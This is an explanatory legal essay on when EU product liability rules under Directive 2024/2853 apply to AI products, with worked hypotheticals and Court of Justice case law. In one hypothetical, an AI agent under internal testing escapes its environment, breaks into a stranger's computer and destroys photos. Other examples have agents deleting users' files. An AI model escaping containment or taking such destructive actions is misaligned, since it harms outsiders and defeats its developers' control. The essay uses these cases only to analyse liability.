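# Implementation lag and the real timeline of AI liability rules in Europe

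## Product liability for AI in Europe and what it means for a rule to bind

Product liability is the part of civil law that makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. The European Union's common rules date from 1985, when the member states agreed on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) after long negotiations. Its successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products (the 2024 Directive), extends the rules to software, including AI systems.

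The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the successor directive in September 2022, and the two lawmaking bodies, the Parliament and the Council, signed it on 23 October 2024, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, but injured people could not yet sue under it. The member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into their own law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, the date given in the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

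### Directives and regulations

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation is law throughout the Union as soon as it takes effect, and courts and companies work from its text. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which sets safety and fundamental-rights requirements for high-risk AI systems, is a regulation. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose the form and methods. *European Union directives*, a guide on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives the example of working time. The directive limits weekly hours, and each country writes the employment law that applies the limit, a step called transposition. Governments must notify the Commission of their measures by a deadline, usually about two years away. If a country fails to do so, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which can impose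 fines.

Each of the EU's 27 member states has its own national law, so a person injured by an AI product in Lyon sues under French law, and a person injured in Kraków sues under Polish law. If the French or Polish law does not yet exist, the directive cannot simply take its place. According to EUR-Lex, individuals can sometimes rely on an untransposed directive against the state but not against another private party, and an AI company is a private party.

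The Commission could have avoided these problems by proposing a regulation. It explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) that it chose a directive because product liability interacts closely with national civil codes, and a directive lets each country fit the rules into its own system. In the same memorandum, it justified having EU rules by warning that manufacturers would otherwise face 27 different sets of rules. The 2024 Directive tries to address both concerns by forbidding countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, unless it allows them.

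Under the new Directive, national law still decides how courts calculate compensation, whether victims receive money for pain and suffering, how certain a judge must be before treating a fact as proven, and what happens procedurally to a party that withholds evidence. In *Product Liability*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, Florian Bruder (2012) discussed the same arrangement under the 1985 Directive. Bruder doubted that strict uniformity was compatible with legislating by directive, and thought that courts had gone on applying their old national principles under the new label. So even if all 27 member states passed their laws on time, those laws would have a common core but differ in these details.

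### Liability without fault

Ordinary liability law requires the victim to show that somebody acted carelessly or on purpose, and strict liability drops that requirement. *Strict Liability* (Wagner 2012) explains that when an accident happens even though the defendant took due care, fault-based law leaves the loss with the victim, while strict liability moves it to the party responsible for the danger. For products, the claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Producers cannot escape liability by showing that they tested the product diligently.

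Wagner adds that product liability is not strict for every kind of defect, which matters a good deal for AI. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Liability for production flaws is strict. If one bottle in a large batch explodes, the producer pays even if no reasonable check would have caught it. But a court can hardly judge a design flaw or a missing warning without asking what a diligent manufacturer would have done, so the definition of "defect" brings negligence back in. Bruder reaches much the same view.

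Users of one version of an AI system normally get the same system, so most disputes will probably concern its design rather than a fault in a single copy, and strict liability is least strict for design. The 2024 Directive partly counters this. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, and a list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. It is unclear how far judges will take this. The manufacturer also keeps the "development risk defence", which lets it escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. If the manufacturer still controls the product after sale, the test covers the period of control as well as the day of launch.

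### What the 2024 Directive adds for AI

The 1985 Directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The 2024 Directive counts software as a product whether it runs on a device, runs in the cloud or is rented as a service, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A free app also counts if it is supplied commercially, for instance in exchange for users' personal data. Open-source software developed and shared outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

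The rules treat AI systems as products but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. Much of what AI systems produce is text, and the wording does not settle how a court should treat someone harmed by following a chatbot's advice.

A producer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. The 2024 Directive's second addition removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update necessary for safety, as long as the matter is within the manufacturer's control. Control exists wherever the manufacturer can still supply updates, as is the case for nearly every commercial AI service. The directive does not itself impose a duty to issue updates. Whether an update also brings an older product under the new rules depends on how much it changes the product.

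People suing a technology company usually struggle to get evidence, because the company has nearly all of it. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can now ask the court to order the defendant to disclose its evidence, which can include documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to a hearing or allowing redactions.

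The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A missing activity log counts as noncompliance where the law requires one. Once a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

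The presumption most relevant to AI deals with complexity. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its effect after disclosure of evidence, the court must presume the missing element, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble of the 2024 Directive lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and does not require claimants to explain the AI system's particular characteristics. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The European Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof entirely because it thought doing so would expose manufacturers to much higher risks and could hamper innovation.

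The new Directive adds medically recognised psychological injury and the destruction or corruption of data to the list of harms, which already included death, bodily injury and property damage. If an AI agent deletes someone's photographs, that person can claim the cost of recovering them unless a free backup exists. The 1985 Directive excluded property damage worth less than €500, but the new one has no such threshold. A company cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to the victim.

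The directive does not cover much of what worries people about AI. Pure financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data, does not trigger liability, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. The Commission considered letting victims of discriminatory recruitment software claim, but its proposal left such harms to other legislation. Only natural persons can claim, and they get nothing for data used partly for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, reports that in October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they handed their login details to an AI agent. The new rules do not cover such losses, so the customer would have to rely on contract law or national fault-based liability, which the directive leaves intact. A companion directive on AI was meant to make fault-based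 claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal.

### From adoption to judgment

An invented case helps distinguish the stages between an EU law and its effect. Ana has diabetes and subscribes to a phone app whose AI model reads her glucose sensor and sets the dose on her insulin pump. The developer runs the model on its own servers and changes it every few weeks. One night in June 2027, just after a change, the model misreads a series of low values and the pump delivers far too much insulin. Ana faints, falls and breaks her hip.

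The directive's adoption in October 2024 created an obligation for Ana's government but gave Ana no rights. Her country's law did not have to conform to the directive until the transposition deadline, although *Directive* (Riesenhuber and Möslein, 2012) points out that a state may not use the waiting period to defeat the directive's purpose. If the deadline passes without a national law, the government is in breach of EU law, but the app's developer is not.

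The next stage is the national law itself. Suppose that Ana's parliament is late and that its act takes effect on 1 April 2027.

The law also has to cover the product. If the developer first supplied the app in September 2026, it is a grandfathered product, and the old rules still apply even though Ana's accident came much later. If the app launched in May 2027, the new rules apply. A launch in January 2027 is troublesome because the app is then a gap product. It arrived after the EU's cut-off date, so it is too new for the old directive, but the national act that should replace the directive was not yet in force.

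A court in Ana's country can apply the new rules to the May app from the day it launches. That day is the binding date, meaning the date from which a rule can decide a claim about a given product in a given country. A binding date requires a national law in force and a product which that law covers. The September app has no binding date unless a later modification is large enough to make it legally a new product. The January app could have one binding date in a country that passed its law on time and a later one, or possibly none, in Ana's.

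The remaining stages, harm and then a claim, follow the binding date and do not change it. Ana is harmed in June. She has three years to bring a claim, counted from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the app's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the Union. Her own country's law governs the case because she lives there, bought the app there and was hurt there. Cross-border cases are harder, since some member states choose the applicable law under a 1973 Hague convention and the others under an EU regulation.

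A first judgment may take years after that. The 2024 Directive obliges countries to publish only the final judgments of their appeal courts and highest courts, so a trial court ruling or a settlement can go unnoticed. The last stage is a ruling from a top court, either the national one or the Court of Justice, which answers questions from national judges and interprets a directive's terms independently of national usage. Until such a ruling, nobody can be sure how much safety the public may expect from a model that doses insulin. These rulings can be slow to arrive. Bruder notes that the Court of Justice decided no case on the 1985 Directive in the first ten years after the deadline for countries to implement it.

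A rule can bind years before any court applies it. A judge who decides Ana's case in 2031 will apply the rules to an app launched in May 2027 and an accident in June 2027, and the developer will owe the money because of what it supplied then. The developer is therefore exposed to liability from launch, and others will learn from the judgment how large that exposure was.

On the eve of the deadline, the rules are therefore set to bind on different dates in different countries and for different products. The wait could also affect developers' incentives. Strict liability is meant to make producers account for the harm that remains even after they take due care. In Wagner's account, this should influence how much of a risky activity they undertake as well as how carefully they do it. Developers have known the start date for two years. The maker of an insulin app could launch before that date,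 start in a country whose parliament is late to adopt the rules, or keep selling an old version instead of replacing it. Each choice could postpone or avoid the new liability, but each also has commercial costs that may outweigh the saving.

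## The legal text on old products, new products and software updates

Whether a developer can gain by launching early, or by keeping an old version on sale, depends on a few provisions that sort products by date. The main one is Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which in its current text applies the new rules to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive from 9 December 2026 but keeps it in force for products that reached the market before that day.

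People injured by a grandfathered AI product can still sue under the 1985 Directive, but if the product is pure software, they may first have to persuade the court that software is a product. They do not get the new right to disclosure or the new presumptions. In Germany, the old law also caps a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill that transposes the 2024 Directive, drops the cap, but only for new products.

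The notes to that bill explain how the German government reads nearly every article, which makes them useful outside Germany too. Parliament passed the reform in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that a committee had made its recommendation on the bill before the vote, so some wording may have changed before the bill passed.

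### The corrected date

For a year and a half the date in Article 2(1) was wrong. The text as first printed, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while Article 21 kept the old law only for those that did so before 9 December. A product launched on 9 December itself fell under neither directive. Recital 63 had the right date. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. They guide interpretation, but they do not bind as articles do.)

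In April 2026 the Council circulated a correction to "8 December". The European Union classed the mistake as an obvious error in all language versions, gave governments eight days to comment, and published the correction on 7 May. The German bill already had the right date in February. The legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) still gave the old date in August, but the law firm Reed Smith told clients about the change in its alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The correction matters only for products launched on 9 December itself.

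The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), set the cut-off at twelve months after entry into force, while the adopted text allows two years. With the original interval, nearly every AI product launched in 2026 would have come under the new rules.

### When an AI product reaches the market

"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free. A model that launched in the United States in October 2026 and in Europe in January 2027 is therefore a new product. A launch in a single member state fixes the date for the whole Union.

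Some products are used without first being supplied to anyone. For these, the test is "putting into service", the first commercial use in the Union. The European Union gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, and the German government refers to equipment that the manufacturer installs or uses itself.

These definitions fit single physical items best. Under Article 17, the ten-year period starts on the day the particular product that caused the damage reached the market. A car that leaves the factory in 2027 is a new product even if its design dates from 2024. Software has no obvious equivalent of the single car. A court could treat an app as one product with one launch date, as in Ana's case, or it could treat each customer's copy or subscription as a separate supply, so that someone who signs up in 2028 gets a new product however old the app is. The directive does not settle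 this, and no court can have ruled on it yet. If each copy counts separately, the exemption for consumer software would cover only people who were already customers in December 2026.

### When a change makes the product new

A substantial modification turns a product into a new one, and Article 4(18) defines the term. If EU or national safety rules for the product contain a threshold, that threshold decides. The AI Act has one for high-risk systems, which depends partly on whether the provider's initial assessment foresaw the change. (It also has a separate exemption for older systems.)

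Where no safety rule contains a threshold, the change has to meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Recital 39 is looser, because a change to the intended functions, to compliance with safety requirements or to the risk profile is enough on its own. Claimants will quote the recital against manufacturers, who will rely on the article, and the article should prevail.

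Manufacturers write their own risk assessments, so they have some influence over the result. A developer that expects to add web browsing, code execution and control of other programs can include them all in the assessment at launch and later say that it foresaw each addition. But a written record that the developer expected a hazard would help any claimant who obtains it.

Recital 40 applies the same principles to physical changes, software updates, upgrades and the continuous learning of an AI system. Not every update is a substantial modification, but when one is, the modified product counts as supplied "at the time that modification is actually made". That date is hard to determine for a system that learns continuously, because small changes may add up to a substantial modification without anyone releasing anything, and a court would have to pick a day.

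A big update by the original developer may bring a grandfathered product under the new rules, but this is less certain than some summaries suggest. Product Law Perspective says that a later substantial modification or update can do so. *Software digital products and AI stricter safety requirements on the horizon*, a note from another law firm, Wolf Theiss, gives the cut-off without this exception. No article in the directive directly settles the question. Article 8(2) treats an outsider who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, and Article 17 restarts the expiry period after a substantial modification, but only the preamble says that the modified product is a new product.

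The German bill leaves the same gap. Its § 23 keeps every product marketed by 8 December 2026 under the old Act without mentioning later modifications, and § 5 creates a new manufacturer only where the product was changed without the original manufacturer's agreement. A developer could therefore argue that its 2024 chatbot remains a 2024 product however much the developer changes it. The claimant probably has the better argument, because the German notes also describe a substantially modified product as new, and it would be odd to treat a product as new when counting the years for claims but as old when choosing the law. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

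Claimants may not always need a substantial modification to use the new rules. Software is a product, so an update is one too, and an update released in 2027 reached the market after the cut-off. The German notes also list updates among the possible components of a product, and the maker of a component can be liable for it. Someone harmed by a faulty patch to an old app could therefore try suing over the patch. Recital 58 weakens this argument, because updates that fall short of a substantial modification do not restart the original product's expiry period, which suggests that a patch is part of the old product. If the argument fails, the developer can say that the defect arose after launch. The 2024 Directive removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control, but only for new products.

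### How long claims can run

The ten-year limit on claims carries over from the 1985 Directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, while the 25-year limit for latent injuries is new. The lawmakers reasoned that indefinite liability would be unreasonable because products age and safety standards rise. An update restarts the count only if it is a substantial modification.

| History of the product | Rules | Ordinary claims end | Claims for latent injury end |
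|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed 1 December 2026, only minor updates | 1985 Directive | December 2036 | December 2036 |
| Marketed 1 December 2026, substantially modified June 2030 | 2024 Directive, if courts follow the preamble | June 2040 | June 2055 |
| Marketed 15 January 2027, only minor updates | 2024 Directive, once national law is in force | January 2037 | January 2052 |
| Marketed 15 January 2027, substantially modified June 2030 | 2024 Directive | June 2040 | June 2055 |

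Grandfathering therefore ends in December 2036. From then on, nobody can bring a new product liability claim over a product that was placed on the market before the cut-off and never substantially changed, and victims will have to rely on contract or on proof of fault.

Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer has no such exemption, so a single substantial update can renew its liability for the entire product.

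### A hosted chatbot that changes every few months

Suppose a company launched a chatbot in 2024, runs it on its own servers and replaces the underlying model every few months. On 9 December 2026 the chatbot is a grandfathered product. In March 2027 the company switches to a model that can also operate the user's computer, and the new model deletes a customer's files.

The customer would call the swap a substantial modification because a tool that used to answer questions can now act, for example by deleting files, which creates a new hazard. The company would answer that it always planned to replace the model regularly and that its risk assessment provides for this. Much depends on how specifically an assessment must foresee a change, which is unsettled. A general statement that the service will improve should not be enough, because any developer could then exempt itself by including one.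 If the new model only gives faster and more accurate answers, the customer's argument is much weaker, since the risk may have fallen.

The customer could also treat the new model as its own product, especially if the company named it and sells access to it separately. The chatbot would then be an old product with a new component.

The choice of regime also affects the standard of safety. Under the old rules, a court considers what safety people could expect when the product went into circulation. Under the new rules, the German government takes the time of the harm as the reference point if the manufacturer still controls the product then. It concludes that manufacturers have to keep up with scientific progress and fix defects that become detectable later. However, the release of a better model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

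### An open-weight model released a week before the cut-off

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, as the newsletter The Rundown AI reported. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. I assume here that people in the EU could download them from the first day.

Ergo might fall under the exemption for non-commercial open-source software, since under recital 14 posting such software in an open repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. But a free release by a large company that promotes the model looks commercial, because the preamble counts products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. Ergo is grandfathered if the release was commercial, and exempt if it was non-commercial and the licence is open enough. Either way, the new rules would not cover the December file unless courts treat each later download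 as a new supply. Amazon could also argue that a bare file of weights is information and not software, because it does nothing until a program runs it. The preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" as information.

A firm that puts the Ergo model into a home-care app in 2027 launches a new product and is liable for defects in all of it, including the model. A firm that retrains the model and distributes the result becomes its manufacturer if the change is substantial and happened outside Amazon's control. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) draws AI companies' attention to this rule. The firm could try to prove that the harm came from a part it did not change, but this is difficult because training can shift weights throughout a network.

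Someone injured by the 2027 app might also sue Amazon as the maker of a defective component, since the app is a new product and the makers of a product and its defective component are jointly liable. Amazon would reply that the component has its own market date. Article 12 gives this some support, because its rule on small software suppliers refers to the time when the software component was placed on the market. The directive does not settle which date applies.

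A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Open-weight licences usually permit modification in general terms, and if that counts as consent, Amazon could not blame a defect on whoever retrained the model. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it, but an express licence goes further than that.

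The German digital industry association Bitkom objected in *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the draft law's term for agreement, *Einverständnis*, is not a legal concept, and asked for the directive's own terms instead. The government kept *Einverständnis*, explaining that in German law the directive's terms refer only to legal transactions and would be misleading.

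Amazon cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. A copy from December 2026 can run unchanged for years, and the old rules apply to it until the claims expire.

### A medical device with a ten-year life

Suppose hospitals expect to use an infusion pump for ten years, and its built-in AI suggests doses to nurses. The rules that apply to each pump depend on when that pump was delivered. One that reaches a hospital directly from the factory on 2 December 2026 is grandfathered, but an identical one delivered on 10 December is not. (If the country's new law is not yet in force, the later pump is a gap product.) Two patients on the same ward could therefore have different rights against the same manufacturer over the same flaw. Rossi and Morales (2026), in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, advise life science companies to prepare for the broader rules on products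 put into circulation after 8 December. Preparing would include keeping good records of when each unit was delivered.

The old rules are stronger for pumps than for chatbots because a pump is a physical object and therefore indisputably a product. A court can also find a life-sustaining device defective because it belongs to a series with a proven defect. This principle appears in the preamble of the 2024 Directive, but the German notes trace it to a Court of Justice judgment of March 2015, when the 1985 Directive was the law.

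The patient with the older pump still lacks several protections, including the help with evidence and the 25-year period. If the manufacturer stops supplying security patches in 2031 and a hacker then exploits a weakness in both pumps, the manufacturer can try to defend itself over the older pump by arguing that the defect arose after delivery. It cannot use that defence for the newer pump if it could still have supplied the patch.

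Bug fixes and security patches probably leave the older pump under the 1985 Directive for its entire life. An update that lets the pump set the dose itself would change its purpose and hazards, and would probably make it a new product. The parties may well disagree about the test, because it is unclear whether medical device law's own procedures for approving changes count as a threshold under Article 4(18) or whether the general two-part test applies.

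The pump's expected life matches the expiry period almost exactly. If a hospital keeps an unmodified pump into 2037, its patients have no product liability claim over it.

### A model that harms outsiders during internal testing

A company tests an unreleased AI agent on its own machines. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into a stranger's home computer and destroys family photographs. The 2024 Directive covers loss of private data, and the victim need not be a customer. But the company has never supplied the agent to anyone, so the claim depends on whether testing counts as "putting into service".

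The definitions give the victim some support. Any first commercial use in the Union is enough, even without payment, and "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The victim's argument is fairly strong if the company's staff already relied on the agent for their daily work. It is weaker if the company was only testing the agent, because the company can say that testing is still part of making the product. If the machines are outside the EU, there is no use in the Union.

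The company could also invoke the exemption for a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The German government, citing recital 49, limits this exemption to cases where a third party took the product out of the production process against the manufacturer's will. That would cover theft of a model's weights but not an agent that got out by itself, because no other person removed it. In most countries Article 2(1) would probably still defeat the claim, since a product that is neither on the market nor in service is outside the directive's scope. But the German bill has no equivalent provision, and everything that is not an old product falls under the new Act. A German case would therefore depend on the exemption, for which the company bears the burden of proof.

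Treating internal use as putting into service would also bring some products under both Article 2(1) and Article 21. If staff had used a model since November 2026 and it went on sale in February 2027, Article 2(1) would apply because the model reached the market after the cut-off, and Article 21 would apply because it was in service before. Counting the internal copy and the copies on sale as separate products would avoid the conflict.

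The likeliest result is that neither directive helps the victim, since the 1985 Directive has a similar exemption. What remains is national fault-based law.

### Which AI products stay under the old rules

The exemption will probably last longest for AI that changes little after delivery, such as downloaded weights and the software inside devices, which can stay exempt until the end of 2036. Hosted services that often gain new abilities will probably lose the exemption soonest, perhaps within a few releases, if courts accept that an original developer's own update can make a product new. If courts reject that, the oldest chatbots would stay exempt even as their models were repeatedly replaced with more capable ones.

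A developer can also keep a 2026 version of a hosted model available alongside newer ones, since many business customers prefer a fixed version that behaves predictably. How long the 2026 version remains exempt then depends on when the developer retires it. Models that stay inside the company are in neither group, and the cut-off date matters only once someone puts them to use or supplies them.

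## The case law on claims in a country that is late

Ana's country passed its new act late, and it took effect in April 2027. If the January version of her insulin app had injured her in February, her court would have had no new law to apply. Some real courts may soon be in that position. Januschewsky (2026), who writes for small Austrian firms, reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

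After the European Union repeals the 1985 Directive, each country's old act stays in force until its own parliament repeals it, so Ana can still sue under her country's act. How much she can also benefit from the 2024 Directive depends on the Court of Justice's rulings about states that miss the deadline for implementing a directive.

### Enforcing the directive against the developer

In January 1989 Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central railway station. Four days later she cancelled by registered letter. An EU directive gave consumers at least seven days to withdraw from contracts made away from a trader's premises, but Italy missed the December 1987 deadline for implementing it, and its implementing law took effect only in March 1992. A company that had taken over the debt demanded payment, and a judge in Florence asked whether she could rely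 on the directive itself.

In *Paola Faccini Dori v Recreb Srl* (1994), the Court of Justice held that the directive's terms were precise enough to apply, but that Faccini Dori could not enforce them against a private company. A directive binds only member states, and the treaty allowed the Community to impose obligations on individuals with immediate effect only through regulations. The Florentine judge had objected that this makes a law effective against some parties and not others, although the state is subject to the law like anyone else. The Court replied that people can enforce directives against a state to stop it from profiting from its own failure to implement them, a reason that does not apply to private traders.

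The same reasoning defeats Ana, however clearly Article 10 sets out the presumption of a defect.

Ana would be better off if the developer were a public body. The Court of Justice's *M. H. Marshall/Southampton and South-West Hampshire Area Health Authority* (1986) allows claimants to rely on a directive against the state in any capacity, including as an employer. Suppose a public hospital builds its own model to sort emergency patients, and the model sends home someone who is having a heart attack. The hospital is a manufacturer even though it built the model for its own use, so the patient could invoke the 2024 Directive against it. Claimants can rely only on provisions that are unconditional and sufficiently precise, and the article on disclosure may fail that test because it leaves much to national law. The hospital could also deny that it put the model into service, since the definition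 requires a commercial activity. If the hospital had bought the model from a private company, the patient would be no better off than Ana.

### Reading the old act in the light of the directive

A court that cannot apply a directive must still try to interpret national law to fit it. In the Court of Justice's *Marleasing SA v La Comercial Internacional de Alimentacion SA* (1990), one Spanish company asked a court to declare another void because its founders had allegedly set it up to defraud creditors. Under the Spanish Civil Code, contracts without a lawful cause had no effect. An EU company-law directive listed the only grounds for annulling a company, and lack of cause was not among them, but Spain had not transposed the directive. The Court repeated that a directive cannot impose obligations on an individual, but it required the Spanish judge to interpret the Code in line with the directive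 as far as possible. This ruled out annulment on any ground not on the list, so the claimant's argument under the Code failed.

The duty covers statutes older than the directive, which matters here because Austria's product liability act dates from 1988 and Ireland's from 1991. But Ana would be asking the judge to widen a company's liability, which is a bolder request than La Comercial's to narrow a general rule.

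The Court of Justice's 2006 *Adeneler* ruling, on the repeated short contracts of Greek public-sector workers, settled when national courts' duty to interpret national law in line with a directive begins. The Greek court had suggested the date of the directive's publication, the transposition deadline, or the day the national law took effect. The Court of Justice chose the deadline, because waiting for a late national law would jeopardise the directive's effectiveness and uniform application. For the 2024 Directive, the duty therefore begins in every country when the December deadline passes. Until then, judges need only avoid interpretations that would seriously compromise the directive's aims after the deadline.

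*Adeneler* also confirms that a judge must respect legal certainty and the principle that laws do not apply retroactively, and may not adopt a reading that contradicts the national text (*contra legem*). Within those limits, the Court of Justice's *Pfeiffer and Others* (2004) requires the judge to consider the whole body of national law. Möllers (2020) points out in *The Principle of Directive-Compliant Development of the Law* that national legal method ultimately determines how far a judge can go. Judges in two late countries could therefore reach different results from similar statutes.

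Software is the part of the 2024 Directive that courts can most easily apply without a new national law. It was unclear whether the word "movable" in the 1985 Directive included software, so a judge can read it either way, and the Court requires the reading that best fits the 2024 Directive's purpose. An AI system launched after the cut-off should therefore count as a product in most countries without a new law. This is harder in Austria, because its 1988 act defines a product as a movable physical thing, and a model on a remote server does not easily fit that definition.

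Such a ruling could also help people injured by grandfathered software. The 2024 Directive does not require a judge to help them, but giving the word "product" two meanings in one statute, depending on when the software was launched, would be awkward.

The old test for a defect is also flexible. It takes all the circumstances into account, so a court can consider a system's ability to keep learning or its security against hackers, both of which the 2024 Directive lists. The ordinary meaning of "personal injury" can include a medically recognised psychological illness.

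Judges cannot use interpretation to change figures and time limits. If the old act excludes property damage below €500, or ends all claims after ten years, a judge cannot drop the threshold or allow 25 years for latent injuries. Judges probably cannot remove the defence that a defect arose after launch either, unless they treat a faulty update as a separate product.

Claimants in a country that is late mostly cannot rely on the new presumptions. The old acts leave the burden of proof on the claimant, and requiring judges to presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, would change the law. Where judges weigh evidence freely, they can still infer a defect from an obvious malfunction or from a company's refusal to hand over its logs. A claimant might win that way, but the old acts don't require the judge to draw the inference.

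Whether she can obtain the logs depends on the code of civil procedure. If the code lets judges order a party to produce documents, her judge should use that power as broadly as the wording allows. If it permits orders only for documents that the claimant can identify precisely, she will struggle, because she does not know what records the developer keeps. If it gives judges no power to order disclosure, her judge cannot create one.

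The binding date of the 2024 Directive thus varies by rule as well as by country. In a late country, courts can apply the rule that software is a product to a claim over a gap product as soon as the deadline has passed. The presumptions and the 25-year period apply only once a national act covers the product.

### Claiming damages from the state

Andrea Francovich worked for an electronics firm in Vicenza for over a year and received only sporadic wages. He won a judgment for about six million lire, but the bailiff found the firm's premises closed on every visit. An EU directive required member states to guarantee employees' unpaid wages from October 1983 if their employer became insolvent, and Italy had not complied. In *Andrea Francovich and Others v Italian Republic* (1991), the Court of Justice held that workers could not claim the guarantee itself, because the directive did not identify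 who had to provide it. They could claim damages from the Italian state if the directive gave rights to individuals, its text made the content of those rights identifiable, and the state's failure caused the loss.

German holidaymakers later used this ruling against their own government. Two tour operators became insolvent in 1993, and their customers either never left or paid their own way home. Germany should have protected them by the end of 1992, but its law took effect only in July 1994. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Member States' Liability for Failure to Implement the EEC Directive* (1996), the Court held in *Dillenkofer* that taking no measures at all by the deadline is in itself a serious breach of EU law. Claimants therefore need not argue about the reasons for the delay. A country that has done nothing by this December's deadline would be in the same position.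 If a country passes a faulty law on time, claimants still have to show that the fault is a serious breach.

Ana should meet the first two conditions, since the 2024 Directive grants rights to injured people and describes them in detail. Causation will be harder. She has to show that she would have recovered more from the developer under the new rules than she can under the old ones. That is simple if the old act took €500 off her claim. But if she lost because she could not prove a defect, she would have to convince the court that disclosure would have turned up something useful, or that a presumption would have applied and the developer could not have rebutted it. The developer still holds the evidence for this, and it is not the defendant in her case against the state.

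A claimant may also need two lawsuits, because the Court treats damages from the state as the remedy when courts cannot interpret national law to comply with the directive. National law governs the claim against the state, but it must not make compensation excessively difficult to obtain. The process can take years, as it did for Francovich, who left his job in April 1984 and waited until November 1991 for the Court's ruling.

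If the state compensates Ana, she may recover her whole loss while the developer still pays only what the old act imposes. State liability therefore does little to restore the incentive that strict liability should create.

### Gap products and late laws that reach back

A late act can cover gap products if it applies to products that reached the market before it took effect. In *Impact v Minister for Agriculture and Food and Others* (2008), the Court of Justice considered, among other questions, whether judges must backdate a late act. A trade union had brought the case for 91 Irish civil servants on fixed-term contracts. Ireland should have transposed the directive on fixed-term work by July 2001, but its act took effect in July 2003. Under Irish law, a statute applies retroactively only if it clearly and unambiguously indicates this. The Court held that the Irish judge had to backdate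 the act only if it contained such an indication.

One Irish department had renewed some contracts for up to eight years shortly before the act took effect. The Court held that a public employer may not use the delay to undermine a directive in this way. This restriction applies only to the state, so a private AI developer that rushes a launch before the national law takes effect breaks no equivalent rule.

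Much therefore depends on how each parliament words its act. According to Januschewsky, Austria's draft would take effect on 9 December 2026 and cover products that reach the market after 8 December. If parliament passes it next spring and keeps the 8 December cutoff, it will probably have indicated clearly enough that the act applies retroactively. Januschewsky advises Austrian developers to prepare as though the new law already applied.

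A parliament could also tie the rules to the date of its own act. Mondaq's *The Future of Product Liability Under Revised EU Directive*, a commentary on Irish law, expects the new rules to cover products marketed after 9 December 2026 or after Irish transposition, and the 1991 act to cover earlier ones. If Ireland were late and chose its own date, an app launched between the two dates would stay under the 1991 act. That would breach the 2024 Directive, whose cut-off does not move when a country is late, but a judge could not rewrite an express date. Germany made a similar choice in 1994, when its late law covered only travel contracts concluded after 1 July for trips starting after 31 October, so the holidaymakers of 1993 had to sue the government.

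The date of the injury also matters. If Ana's accident happens in June 2027, the April act is already in force and only the app's launch predates it, so applying the act to her is hardly retroactive. If the accident happened in February, the act would have to change the developer's liability for a past event. The developer could argue that it bought insurance under the law then in force, and that *Faccini Dori* allowed it to disregard an untransposed directive. Ana could answer that the EU had published the cut-off date two years earlier. National constitutional law will affect who wins. In its 2022 *Volvo and DAF Trucks* ruling, on an earlier liability directive, the Court was stricter about backdating substantive rules than procedural ones.

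### Two victims of one AI product

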